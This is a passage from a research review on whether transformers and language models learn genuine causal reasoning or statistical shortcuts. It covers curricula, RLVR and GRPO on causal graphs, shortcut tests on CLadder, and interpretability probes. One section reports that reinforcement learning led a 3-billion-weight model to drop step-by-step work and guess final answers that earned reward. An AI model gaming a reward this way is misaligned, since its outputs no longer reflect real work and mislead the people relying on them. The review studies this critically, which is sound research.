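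Networks that infer the direction of causation have the same limits. In *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on 15,000 simulated datasets to decide whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Passive data can reveal the direction under some assumptions. For example, if Y is a curved function of X plus independent noise, writing X as a function of Y usually leaves noise that depends on Y. If the function is a straight line and the noise is bell-shaped, both directions generally fit equally well.

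The network made few errors on new datasets from the class of SCMs it was trained on, and for most classes it did about as well as methods designed for them. It failed on types of function or noise missing from its training data. Training on a mixture of several identifiable classes significantly improved generalisation, but mainly by widening the set of assumptions the network could recognise. Montagna and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data determines a learned method's assumptions, just as the choice of algorithm does for a traditional method.

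### An independent comparison

Developers of causal networks have mostly tested them on data that suit the networks' priors. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these networks, Do-PFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM, on 40 simulated worlds. Within each world, the people, the outcomes and the true effects stay the same, and only the extra information given to the network changes. This information can be the confounder itself, noisy measurements of it, the intermediate step through which the treatment works, or a random nudge that affects the outcome only by changing who gets the treatment. Each is enough to identify the effect, but with a different calculation.

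None of the three networks was best in all four cases. CausalFM was best in the case with the random nudge. In the other three, the most accurate method combined TabPFN, a network trained to make predictions from tables, with a conventional formula for the causal step. Enström and colleagues similarly found that a network did best on logic puzzles when a program handled the rest of the procedure. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Do-PFN and CausalPFN, because they received the extra information as ordinary columns and their training had not covered all four cases.

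Stronger evidence comes from another test, in which the researchers reversed the confounder's influence on the outcome without changing the treatment's effect. CausalPFN's estimates of that effect changed anyway. When the researchers doubled the treatment's effect, Do-PFN's estimates did not increase to match. So despite very varied training, neither network had learned a general procedure for separating causes from correlations.

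The results also depended on how well the prior matched the test. ACIC 2016 is a set of tasks with real patient characteristics and simulated outcomes. It has no hidden confounding, which is what CausalPFN's prior assumes. On these tasks, CausalPFN had a mean squared error of 3.2, compared with 31.5 for Do-PFN, 8.3 for a causal forest (a standard method), and 1.1 for the best combination of TabPFN with a conventional procedure. So training on a broader range of worlds did not make Do-PFN more reliable on this narrower type of problem.

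### Inferring a hidden common cause

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, looked inside networks that had to generalise from very few causal models. They trained 45 transformers with only 4,051 weights each on sequences of symbols from three causal models, each with its own alphabet. In each model, a binary common cause affects two other variables, each of which matches the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the model. The symbols for the three variables appear in random order, so position doesn't reveal which is the cause.

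For one of the models, the networks never practised inferring the cause after seeing both effects. They did practise this for the other two models. With a probability of 0.8, one effect implies an 80% chance that the cause has the same value. Two effects that agree should raise this to

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%.

The networks largely applied this reasoning to the model they had not practised it on. Their predictions there were far better than a random baseline, but about ten times further from the correct probabilities than their predictions overall. They weighted one effect correctly but added too little weight for the second.

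Mohammadpour and Franke traced the calculation to one direction in the networks' internal activity, which encoded which of the cause's two values the evidence favoured. A later step scaled this signal up according to how many effects had appeared. Changing the activity along this direction changed the predictions for the cause and the unseen effect together, roughly as probability theory requires. This is much stronger evidence of a shared procedure than accuracy alone.

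However, the procedure concerns association, and a chain in which one effect influences the supposed cause, which then influences the other effect, can produce exactly the same sequences. Mohammadpour and Franke accept that their setup can't reveal the variable's precise causal role. They also didn't vary the number of models in training, so the study shows that some generalisation is possible after training on very few models, but it doesn't show that more variety improves it.

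### Which kinds of variety matter?

Varying the causal structure helped most clearly when the training data included cases where a shortcut fails. Flipped links broke the connection between the order of mention and the direction of causation, while longer plain chains would have left it intact. BERT may have kept failing on a slightly changed puzzle generator, even after training on two generators, because the statistical features were still useful on both training generators. The thresholds found with urns and Markov chains depend on the number of tasks, but whether a model learns a shortcut seems to depend less on that number than on whether any of the tasks contradict the shortcut.

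Variety in wording is a separate matter, as the failure with longer names shows. Llama's training carried over to benchmarks with different wording, perhaps because the model, unlike a small network trained from scratch, had already learned from a wide range of text.

The strongest reason for caution is that the researchers chose tasks whose answers required causal structure. Vashishtha and colleagues worked out every label from the graph, Robertson and colleagues simulated the interventions, and Lampinen and colleagues supplied an expert that knew how to experiment. In each case, confusing a correlation with a cause raised the training loss. With ordinary text or hospital records, that mistake doesn't reliably raise the loss. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, patients who take a drug survive more often even though the drug lowers survival. A network that predicts survival from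 passive records lowers its loss by learning that association. Records from more hospitals that prescribe the drug in the same way would only reinforce it.

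## Do harder tasks, introduced step by step, help?

When the training data includes cases where a shortcut fails, a procedure that handles them correctly gets a lower loss, but gradient descent may still not find it. If a task is so hard that every partial solution does no better than guessing, the loss gives almost no indication of which weights to change. Easier versions of the task, or help with its intermediate steps, can give that indication.

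### Why a hard task can give no signal

The standard example is the parity rule again, this time with a hidden subset. Suppose a lamp has ten switches and is on when an odd number of a certain three are up. Someone who has identified two of those three can predict the lamp no better than someone who has identified none. Whatever positions the two are in, the third is up half the time, so the lamp is on half the time.

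Gradient descent depends on partial progress, so it does badly here. Suppose the hidden subset is chosen at random from d switches. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves that the gradient then varies very little with the choice of subset. Its variance across the possible subsets is at most

G² / 2^d,

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With 30 switches, 2^d is about a billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the right answer is typically no more than about 1/33,000 of G. With 100 switches, it is about a thousand million million times smaller than G. The reason is that any two parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs. They are therefore uncorrelated, and one gradient can't point towards more than a few of the 2^d rules at once.

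The other two obstacles are absent, since a small network can represent parity and a standard method from algebra can find the subset from roughly as many examples as there are switches. The remaining obstacle is the search, which is difficult with the networks and starting weights that people normally use. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent can learn parity efficiently with small enough batches and specially constructed starting weights.

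### Easy examples first

A curriculum orders training from easier to harder tasks. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) compares two ways of training on the same mixture of examples. In most examples, each switch is equally likely to be up or down. In a small share, which the paper calls sparse, very few switches are up. The curriculum starts with only the sparse examples and then uses the whole mixture, while ordinary training uses the whole mixture throughout.

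In the experiments, the lamp depends on five of 100 switches, and in a typical sparse example each switch has a 1% chance of being up. If one of the five is up, the lamp is on 96% of the time, compared with 5% if one of the other 95 is up. In the ordinary examples, the lamp is on 50% of the time in either case. The sparse examples therefore make it possible to identify each relevant switch separately.

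Abbe and colleagues proved that this can greatly reduce training. If sparse examples are rarer than about one in d⁴, a small network with a curriculum needs a number of steps roughly proportional to d. Without a curriculum, no network of similar size can learn a parity of six or more switches in fewer than about d² steps. For d = 100 switches, ignoring constant factors, that means 100 steps with a curriculum and at least 10,000 without one. The proof simplifies training in some ways, such as training one layer at a time and adding noise to the gradient. Nobody has proved a similar lower limit for gradient descent without the added noise.

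Experiments with ordinary training showed the same pattern. The number of training steps grew as sparse examples became rarer, but only without a curriculum. When half of the examples were sparse, the curriculum was harmful. It seems to help mainly when easy examples are too rare to have much influence in a random mixture.

Easy, sparse examples are not enough on their own. The rule "the lamp is on if any of the five switches is up" is right for 99.9% of them, because two of the five are hardly ever up together, but it is right for only 53% of ordinary examples. The network can learn which switches matter from the sparse examples, but it needs the ordinary ones to distinguish parity from this shortcut.

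The method also does not suit every task. When the target combined a parity of five switches with a less important parity of six others, the curriculum helped the network learn only the first parity. Counting the raised switches is enough to sort these examples by difficulty, but most real tasks have no such simple measure.

### Supervised intermediate steps

Another remedy is to keep the hard task but also train the network to produce its intermediate results. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) studies the parity of a hidden subset containing half of the input bits. The intermediate results are the parities of pairs of bits in the subset, then the parities of pairs of those pairs, and so on up to the whole subset.

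Suppose four of eight bits matter and their values are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The first pair has an odd sum, so its result is 1. The second pair has an even sum, so its result is 0. These two results add up to 1, so the sum of all four bits is odd. During training, the network learns to predict each result from the correct earlier ones, but in use it has to rely on its own earlier predictions.

The advantage grows quickly with the number of bits. With 128 bits, there are about 2 × 10^37 possible subsets of 64, but only 8,128 possible pairs for an intermediate step that combines two of the original bits. Each step is a parity task small enough for gradient descent to learn. Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can learn the whole task this way, using numbers of examples and training steps that grow only as a fixed power of the number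 of bits. At worst, the steps' error rates add up, so if each of the 63 steps goes wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 6.3% of the time.

The result extends to every problem in P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn some of these problems from final answers alone. Besides giving a transformer extra computation, written steps can therefore make a correct solution easier to find if training includes correct examples of them.

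However, someone has to supply the steps, and for parity this requires already knowing the hidden subset. The steps are easier to supply for causal questions with a fully stated model, because a program can compute every intermediate value from the model.

### Causal models that grow one variable at a time

In *CauSim*, Astorga and colleagues used such programs to train language models on causal questions of increasing size. They had GPT-5 write SCMs as Python code, starting with one variable and adding one at a time up to ten. For each new variable, GPT-5 first planned which existing variables would cause it and which it would affect, then wrote the code for the new variable and any it affected. An ordinary program rejected the result if it contained a causal loop, had the wrong structure or failed to run.

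Building a structural causal model (SCM) in small steps was more reliable than writing it all at once. When asked for a connected SCM with 20 variables in one go, GPT-5 produced a valid one in 50 of 100 attempts.

The variables had meaningless four-letter names and took a few discrete values, such as "T" or "F". A rule could make "mevu" copy another variable in one form if its noise term was "m" and in a different form if it was "n". The language model received the complete code and an intervention or counterfactual question. It had to give the resulting value of every variable rather than just one, which made lucky guesses less likely.

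A program checked each answer by running the modified SCM. For a counterfactual question, several noise values can be consistent with what happened, so the program tried all of them and accepted any answer that at least one produced. The model therefore has to trace causes and effects, but not calculate probabilities such as the 0.5 for free shorts.

### Four training orders

Astorga and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights, on its own correct solutions. The model attempted each question, a program discarded the wrong answers, and training made the remaining solutions more probable. With this method, the model can learn only from questions it sometimes gets right. A related model with 7 billion weights, without this training, solved about 64% of counterfactual questions with two variables but only 8% with eight.

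They compared four training orders, each with 64,800 questions:

| Order | Number of variables | Solutions written by |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 2, then 4, 6 and 8 | The latest version of the model |
| All at once | 2, then 4, 6 and 8 | The starting model |
| Easy only | 2 | The starting model |
| Hard only | 8 | The starting model |

The progressive order gave the best results. It beat the all-at-once order even though both moved from small SCMs to large ones. The difference was that the progressive model improved at each size before it attempted the next, so it could write correct solutions that the starting model could not.

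Practice on small SCMs could help a model learn larger ones by raising its accuracy on each variable. If a model gets each variable right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it solves 64% of two-variable questions and 17% of eight-variable ones. If practice raises the rate per variable to 90%, the model solves 43% of eight-variable questions, which gives it about two and a half times as many correct solutions to learn from.

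The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. The budget limited the number of questions, not correct solutions, so the hard-only model probably had far fewer examples to train on. The comparison also lacked a model that kept updating its solutions while training on the four sizes in random order. The result is good evidence that a model should be able to solve part of the next level before training moves there, but weaker evidence that the exact sequence matters.

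The next table includes a model trained in the progressive order on nine times as many questions. The scores are percentages of correct answers on new SCMs with one to ten variables. The medical SCMs used clinical concepts that did not appear in its training.

| Model | Nonsense variables | Medical variables |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights, before training | 14.73 | 18.26 |
| The same model after training | 39.18 | 31.07 |
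| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights, untrained | 22.48 | 28.90 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights, untrained | 25.83 | 39.59 |
| GPT-5.5, untrained | 44.73 | 60.88 |

"Untrained" means without this causal training. The small model came close to GPT-5.5 on nonsense variables, but it improved only about half as much on medical ones and remained far behind GPT-5.5 there. So part of what it learned was specific to the kind of SCM it was trained on.

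Some of the skill carried over to other forms. On ten-variable medical SCMs described in ordinary language, training on code alone raised accuracy from 2% to 15.5%. Training on code and then on ordinary-language descriptions of nonsense SCMs raised it to 20.5%, while training on those descriptions alone raised it to only 8.5%. Starting with an easier form seems to have helped here too, though the model trained on both was also trained on twice as many questions.

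Astorga and colleagues state that these gains don't show the model has learned invariant causal mechanisms, meaning rules that remain correct when other parts of a system change. It could still be using regularities in how the questions were written. They also note that the training can cover only the kinds of SCM the generating model produces, and their checks test whether a program is valid, not whether it is realistic or different from the others. A model trained on SCMs it had written improved about as much as one trained on GPT-5's, but they tested only one round of self-improvement.

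### Rewards for correct answers on causal graphs

RLVR, which rewards a model for correct final answers, also depends on early success. In GRPO, a common form of RLVR, the model attempts each question several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from that question.

Suppose the model makes 32 attempts at each question. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, all 32 fail on about 3% of questions. With a 1% chance, all 32 fail on about 72%, and with a 0.1% chance, on about 97%. As with parity, the training signal almost disappears on tasks that are far too hard.

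*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested RLVR on random causal graphs with ten yes-or-no variables. Each question stated the whole graph and all its probabilities. The model had to calculate the distribution of one variable, given an observation, an intervention, or both in a counterfactual. An answer counted as correct only if it was within 0.01 of the exact one. The main analysis left out questions where the observation or intervention made no measurable difference, because a model could ignore it and still be right.

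They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion weights, using 8,000 questions of one type at a time. RLVR let the models write out their reasoning and rewarded them mostly for the final answer and slightly for the format. The supervised fine-tuning they compared it with trained the models to output the correct probabilities immediately. The two methods therefore also differ in whether the model writes out steps before answering.

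In models with 7 and 32 billion weights, RLVR did better than supervised fine-tuning on association and intervention queries, and also when the test used a different type of query from the training. Its advantage was on questions that involved many variables, while supervised fine-tuning tended to do better on simpler ones. But RLVR did worse in the 3-billion model on all three types of query, and at every size when the models were both trained and tested on counterfactuals.

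Before RLVR, the 3-billion-parameter model worked step by step but rarely reached the right answer. After RLVR, it usually wrote down a number without any calculation. Lu and colleagues suggest that the high failure rate of its step-by-step attempts could explain this change. The reward depends mainly on the final answer, so training can strengthen guessing, or any other strategy that earns reward, over a step-by-step attempt that ends in a wrong answer.

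After RLVR, the larger models more often used the better method of eliminating variables one or two at a time, especially on difficult questions. To find the probability of the last variable in a chain of ten, eliminating one variable at a time takes nine short sums, while a single sum over all combinations of the other nine has 512 terms. The larger models also made fewer errors such as treating an intervention as an observation. OpenAI's o4-mini, which classified the solutions for this analysis, agreed with one of the researchers on 37 of 40 judgements about the method and 25 of 30 about errors, so the finding about errors is less certain.

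Much of the success came from ability the models already had. The 32-billion-parameter model did better on association and intervention queries when asked to reason, with no causal training, than after supervised fine-tuning to answer directly.

On counterfactuals, the solutions the researchers examined never set up the problem correctly. A standard method uses two copies of the causal model, one for what happened and one for the hypothetical case, with the same noise in both. Training can't reward this method if the network never carries it out, and describing it in the instructions hardly changed accuracy.

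Lu and colleagues also tried an automatic curriculum that skipped questions the model answered correctly in fewer than 4 or more than 28 of 32 attempts. It made no significant difference. This is not very surprising, because GRPO already learns nothing about the answer from questions on which every attempt fails. Skipping those questions can save computation, but it doesn't produce any new correct answers.

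### Supervised examples before rewards

Developers can try to give a model any initial competence it needs before reinforcement learning begins. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) did this with a "cold start", a short period of supervised fine-tuning. Their model had 14 billion weights and had already had some training in step-by-step reasoning.

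The questions came from random ten-variable graphs and covered seven quantities, including the average effect of a treatment and the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an outcome that followed a treatment would not have occurred without it. Each question stated the relevant causal links and probabilities, and the model had to give a number to four decimal places and a yes-or-no answer.

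After the cold start, the researchers compared five methods of further training. They tested the models on CaLM, a benchmark whose method of generating questions they had copied to make the training data. The cold start raised accuracy from 27.2% to 51.0%. DPO and KTO, which learn from a fixed collection of good and bad solutions, reached 52.4% and 57.4%. Further supervised fine-tuning reached 70.2%. The two methods that reward the model's own attempts scored highest, with 92.1% for PPO and 93.5% for GRPO. OpenAI's o3 scored 55.4% without this training.

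The results for individual tasks show how much initial competence GRPO needed:

| Task | At first | After the cold start | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | 1.4% | 78.8% | 92.8% |
| Probability of sufficiency | 6.6% | 71.4% | 86.6% |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 21.0% | 15.6% | 90.0% |
| Average of all seven | 27.2% | 51.0% | 93.5% |

On the first two tasks, the cold start accounted for most of the improvement. On the third, it lowered accuracy, but GRPO then raised accuracy from 15.6% to 90.0%, so occasional success can be enough for GRPO to learn from. All five methods began after the same cold start, so the comparison doesn't show how well GRPO would have done without it.

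Chen and colleagues also made several harder versions of the test. Removing the sentence that named the quantity to calculate lowered the average score for PPO and GRPO by 3.2 percentage points and the supervised model's score by 30.7 points. On questions that required adjusting for a confounder, GRPO scored 86.5%, the supervised model 53.9% and the cold-start model 39.2%. When they removed two necessary facts, GRPO scored 86.5% and the supervised model 54.4%. These tests make it unlikely that the GRPO model relied only on the wording of the instructions.

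The comparison with o3 is less convincing because the training questions came from the same generator as the test questions, and answers had to match exactly to be marked correct. Alibaba's Qwen3, with 235 billion weights, scored 0% on four of the seven tasks, which suggests that the required answer format caused some of the failures.

At least one of the dataset's answers also appears to be wrong. In a sample question about the effect of treatment on the treated, an outcome has a 43.58% chance when traffic is light and a 5.11% chance when it is heavy, with no confounder. The question is whether the outcome would have been more likely for the light-traffic group if their traffic had been heavy. It would have been less likely, but the dataset's answer is "yes" because its formula subtracts the numbers in the opposite order. If other questions follow this pattern, part of the gain on this task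 comes from learning the dataset's convention. That would help explain why o3 scored only 30% on this task, compared with 84% on average treatment effects.

Easier questions and a better-prepared model may explain why these results seem to conflict with the failure of RLVR on counterfactuals in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. Their questions are much harder because they require inference about the noise across a whole graph, whereas the traffic question needs one subtraction once the model knows the formula. The model here also began with more reasoning ability and had the cold start.

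Model size alone doesn't determine the result. After GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model related to the main one reached 58.5%, while an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama reached 86.1%. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 91.6%, slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter one.

### What difficulty adds to variety

Variety in training helps when it includes cases where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Difficulty affects whether the model has to carry out many steps reliably, and whether it succeeds often enough to learn from its attempts. Neither variety nor difficulty can replace the other. In the axiomatic training experiments, for example, longer plain chains were harder, but a network could still answer using the order in which the text mentioned the variables.

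Astorga and colleagues tested whether using more distinct SCMs helps when the number of questions is fixed. At every size, they used 180 SCMs with five questions each, 60 with 15 each, or 20 with 45 each. Accuracy on nonsense variables was 25.6%, 25.7% and 26.0% respectively, so the number of SCMs made almost no difference. Lampinen and colleagues' agent generalised much worse with fewer causal structures, but it had to discover each graph, and the smaller sets of structures also left out certain links. When the question states the whole model, the difficulty is more in doing the calculation.

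The kind of mechanism may matter more than the number of SCMs. Astorga and colleagues also trained on random SCMs in which every variable with causes followed the same simple logical rule. On counterfactual questions from four outside sources, this raised average accuracy from 10.8% to 11.2% or 12.0%, depending on the rule. Training on SCMs written by a language model raised it to 18.2%. The two types of SCM differed in other ways, so the variety of mechanisms is only one possible explanation.

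For a developer, the most useful measure of difficulty is how often the current model succeeds. The model learns little from questions it always gets right, and it has no correct attempts to learn from if it always fails. Developers can use smaller causal models or worked examples to help it succeed some of the time, then increase the difficulty as it improves. This applies when a checker has the right answer, as in all three causal studies, where the questions supplied enough causal information to determine it. If the data don't determine an effect, increasing the difficulty gradually can't reveal it.

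## How can one tell causal reasoning from a shortcut?

Training on causal questions can raise a language model's score a lot, but as Astorga and colleagues acknowledge, a higher score doesn't show whether the model has learned causal rules or patterns in how the questions were written. To distinguish the two, researchers can change the questions so that a shortcut gives a different answer from the correct procedure, test the model on a new task that depends on the same causes, or examine its internal computation.

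### Changing the questions

The simplest change is to test the model on the same kind of problem from a different source. If it fails on the new problems, as BERT did on logic puzzles from another generator, that is strong evidence that it learned a shortcut. Success is weaker evidence of causal reasoning, since a shortcut may also work on the new problems, as the order of mention probably did on longer causal chains.

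Replacing familiar variable names with invented ones shows whether a model depends on causal facts it has read. On CLadder, the benchmark of questions that state a causal model, Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 94.2% on ordinary questions, 94.1% on questions with nonsense words and 95.2% on questions that contradict common sense, so it was not relying on remembered facts about the variables. But this test can't detect a shortcut that uses the numbers, such as comparing the two stated probabilities, because that works equally well whatever the variables are called.

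A more demanding test keeps the numbers and changes the causal graph. Suppose 74% of people in shorts buy ice cream, compared with 26% of other people, and the question is whether handing out shorts would raise sales. If the model is told that the sun causes people both to wear shorts and to buy ice cream, and that shorts have no effect on purchases, the answer is no. If it is told instead that shorts affect purchases and that the two have no common cause, the answer is yes. A model that only compares the percentages gives the same answer both times. It scores zero if a pair counts as correct only when both answers are right, while random guessing scores 25%.

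A program can generate such variants. In Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli's *CausalARC* (2025), each task is a puzzle in which one grid of coloured squares turns into another, and an SCM written as code produces the grids. Running the code again with the same random numbers but one altered rule gives a counterfactual version of the same case. The code can produce new cases at any time, so a model can't have memorised them, though it could still have learned patterns that the code puts into every case.

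### Removing the information that a causal answer needs

Clarke and colleagues found many such patterns in CLadder. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on features such as the length of the question, the first two probabilities and the presence of words like "increase". The classifier had no access to the causal graph but answered 87% of the questions correctly.

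When the researchers deleted the causal graph, the background conditions, or both from the questions, the accuracy of five leading language models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Deleting a single unimportant word could lower accuracy more. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but almost never did after the researchers cut "hard" from "hard-working".

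The deletions show that a model can do well on CLadder without causal reasoning, but not that it ignores the graph when the question includes it. A person who knew how to do the calculation would also have to guess if a number were missing, and could often guess correctly from the story, which largely determines the direction of the effect in much of CLadder. The result for "hard-working" is better evidence that a model isn't following a reliable procedure, because removing that word doesn't change the correct answer.

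The scores for separate types of question give a more mixed picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, without reasoning | GPT-5.5, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 |
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Correlation | 90.4 | 70.5 | 94.2 |
| Counterfactuals without randomness | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 |

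On counterfactuals without randomness, the random forest did no better than guessing, so its features can't explain GPT-5.5's 94.0%. The 24-point gain from reasoning suggests that the model was calculating the answers. Some evidence also suggests that the newest models tested had not fully learned CLadder's patterns. On questions about collider bias, the right answer depends only on whether the question is phrased negatively. The random forest got all of these right, but GPT-5.6 Sol got only 69.7% right, even with reasoning.

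Clarke and colleagues consider it more likely that the models learned superficial patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. CLadder has been public since 2023, and four open models that initially scored between 52% and 64% all exceeded 94% after training on 16,000 of its questions. A language model can therefore learn patterns that the random forest missed. All the commercial models scored close to chance on CounterBench, but this doesn't establish whether they relied on superficial patterns in CLadder. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers on CounterBench, and the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1% there, so CounterBench seems to contain some of the same patterns.

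### Larger causal graphs

A model that has learned a general procedure should be able to apply it to larger graphs than it has seen. But its accuracy can fall on larger graphs even if it uses the right procedure throughout, because a longer calculation leaves more room for error.

Recording a model's intermediate steps can help distinguish between these explanations. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find the direct causes of an outcome by running experiments on systems of 6 to 18 variables. As the systems grew, the average number of possible causes it left unresolved rose from 4.6 to 8.5. Among those it did resolve, it identified about the same share of the true causes, 48% in the smallest systems and 44% in the largest. Size mainly affected how much of the problem the model finished, rather than how well it judged the evidence it had.

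### Giving the network a new task

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and also gives the forces on the planets, so it applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits had learned Newton's law.

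Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, using the correct forces for 1% of the positions as training data. If the network had already been using Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but the forces it predicted were inaccurate.

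To find out what rule the network was following, the researchers fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its outputs. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. None were close to Newton's, and three didn't include the distance. When the researchers gave a separate model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered the correct law for every sample.

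The network had enough information to work out the force in this test, even though an orbit contains almost no information about the mass of a light planet. For each system, the fine-tuning data included two correct force values, so the network only had to work out how the force changed with distance. It also failed on our own solar system, where the researchers had rescaled the forces so that the masses didn't matter.

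Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict the next move, and the networks' preferred moves were legal about 90% of the time. They then gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the networks on 100 labelled games, and checked whether different sequences of moves that led to the same board got the same label. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70. A transformer that had not been trained to predict moves scored 0.71, so that training had not made it more likely to give such sequences the same label. The networks tended instead to group boards that allowed the same next moves, which was enough for predicting moves.

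These results show that the networks had not learned the forces or the board in a form that fine-tuning could easily use. The original predictions may still have used them, because fine-tuning changes the weights and may itself learn a shortcut. Predicting the orbits also didn't require learning about forces. The simulated planets did not affect one another, so each followed an ellipse, and Kepler's description predicted its path as well as Newton's law did.

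### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also use a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a physical quantity from a network's internal activity. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) used probes on transformers trained to predict orbits. When a network could see a planet's last 100 positions, the probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the forces less accurately, but when it could see only the last two, the reverse was true. Two positions are enough for Newton's law because they give the planet's location and velocity.

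Choosing the network with the better long-term predictions would have meant choosing the one that saw 100 positions, which encoded the physical mechanism less precisely. The researchers attribute part of the earlier failure to Vafa and colleagues' decision to divide each axis into 7,000 separate tokens, because the network then had to learn from scratch which positions were close together.

A probe shows that a network's activity contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Even in the network that encoded the ellipse, the probes accounted for about 90% of the variation in the forces. The force on a planet depends on its position in its orbit, so a probe could recover the force even if the network never used it.

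Causal abstraction tests whether the network uses the information in its internal states. Researchers propose an algorithm the network might be running and choose an internal state they think holds one of the algorithm's intermediate results. They replace this state with the corresponding state from another input and check whether the output changes as it would if they made the same replacement in the algorithm.

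For example, suppose the rules of a logic puzzle are "if kind, then calm" and "if calm, then brave". In the first version Alice is kind, so one can conclude by forward chaining that she is brave. In the second she is tall instead, and nothing follows. Researchers suspect that a certain vector in the middle of the network records whether she is calm. To test this, they run the network on the second version but replace this vector with the one from the first. If they are right, the network now answers that Alice is brave, even though the text doesn't imply that she is calm. Its answers to questions that don't depend on calmness should stay the same. If this works for many puzzles and many intermediate conclusions, it is strong evidence that the network is using forward chaining, because a network that only counted the rules would be very unlikely to pass.

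Mohammadpour and Franke, who intervened in this way on their small transformers, distinguish causal relations inside the network from causal relations in the process that produced its data. Intervening on internal states can establish only the first kind, such as whether a vector influences the answer.

The method also requires a precise hypothesis about the algorithm. Forming one is feasible for a tiny network and a task with three variables, but much harder for a large language model. Researchers who try enough internal states may find one that fits by chance, so they need to confirm the result on new inputs.

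### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A correct answer to a causal question can come from reasoning that would fail on other questions. In the ice cream example, the chance of a purchase when it is sunny is 0.8 whether we observe the sun or make it shine, because the weather and the purchases have no common cause. A model that relies on the correlation is therefore right that more sunshine would raise sales, but the same reasoning would lead it to the wrong answer about whether free shorts would raise them.

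Pearl's three levels are often called the rungs of a ladder, so Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, call it "rung collapse" when a model answers an intervention query with an association. They point out that a reward for the final answer can't penalise this when causal and associative reasoning give the same answer. If all 100 training questions are like the one about sunshine, a model that relies on correlations gets the full reward, and training strengthens the habit. If ten of them are like the one about shorts, the model loses reward on those ten, so training can correct the habit.

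They also proved a separation theorem about a case like the free shorts. A hidden common cause affects both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. The theorem has two parts:

- A learner whose reward depends only on X and Y can't rule out that X causes Y, because the correlation fits both explanations.
- A learner that can also set X, records what happens to Y, and looks for a hidden common cause when its predictions keep failing will eventually reach a causal model that agrees with all its experiments. This requires enough trials and assumes that no causal effects cancel out exactly.

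In a simulation of this case, the learner that relied on outcome rewards became 99% confident that X causes Y. The learner that used interventions fell to 1% confidence in that claim within about 50 trials.

The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but the comparison gives one learner experimental data that the other lacks. So, like the causal hierarchy theorem, it mainly shows that experiments are valuable, not that rewards for outcomes always fail. If an agent handed out shorts at random and was rewarded for the number of ice creams sold, the reward itself would contain the causal information.

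Chang and Geng tested six language models on 1,360 written scenarios in which the correlation suggests the wrong answer. They then returned to the scenarios each model got wrong. In one condition they only asked, "Are you sure?" In the other they criticised the model's causal reasoning, for example by naming a confounder it had ignored.

| Model | Scenarios answered wrongly | Errors corrected after "Are you sure?" | Errors corrected after causal critique |
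|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 24.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.9% | 100% | 83.3% |

GPT-5.2 made such errors in only 3.7% of the scenarios. It corrected 24.5% of them when asked whether it was sure and 77.6% after the critique, so it could often reach the right answer but had not done so unprompted. The figures for the strongest models are based on only about 50 errors for GPT-5.2 and 12 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude did worse with the critique, but by only two answers.

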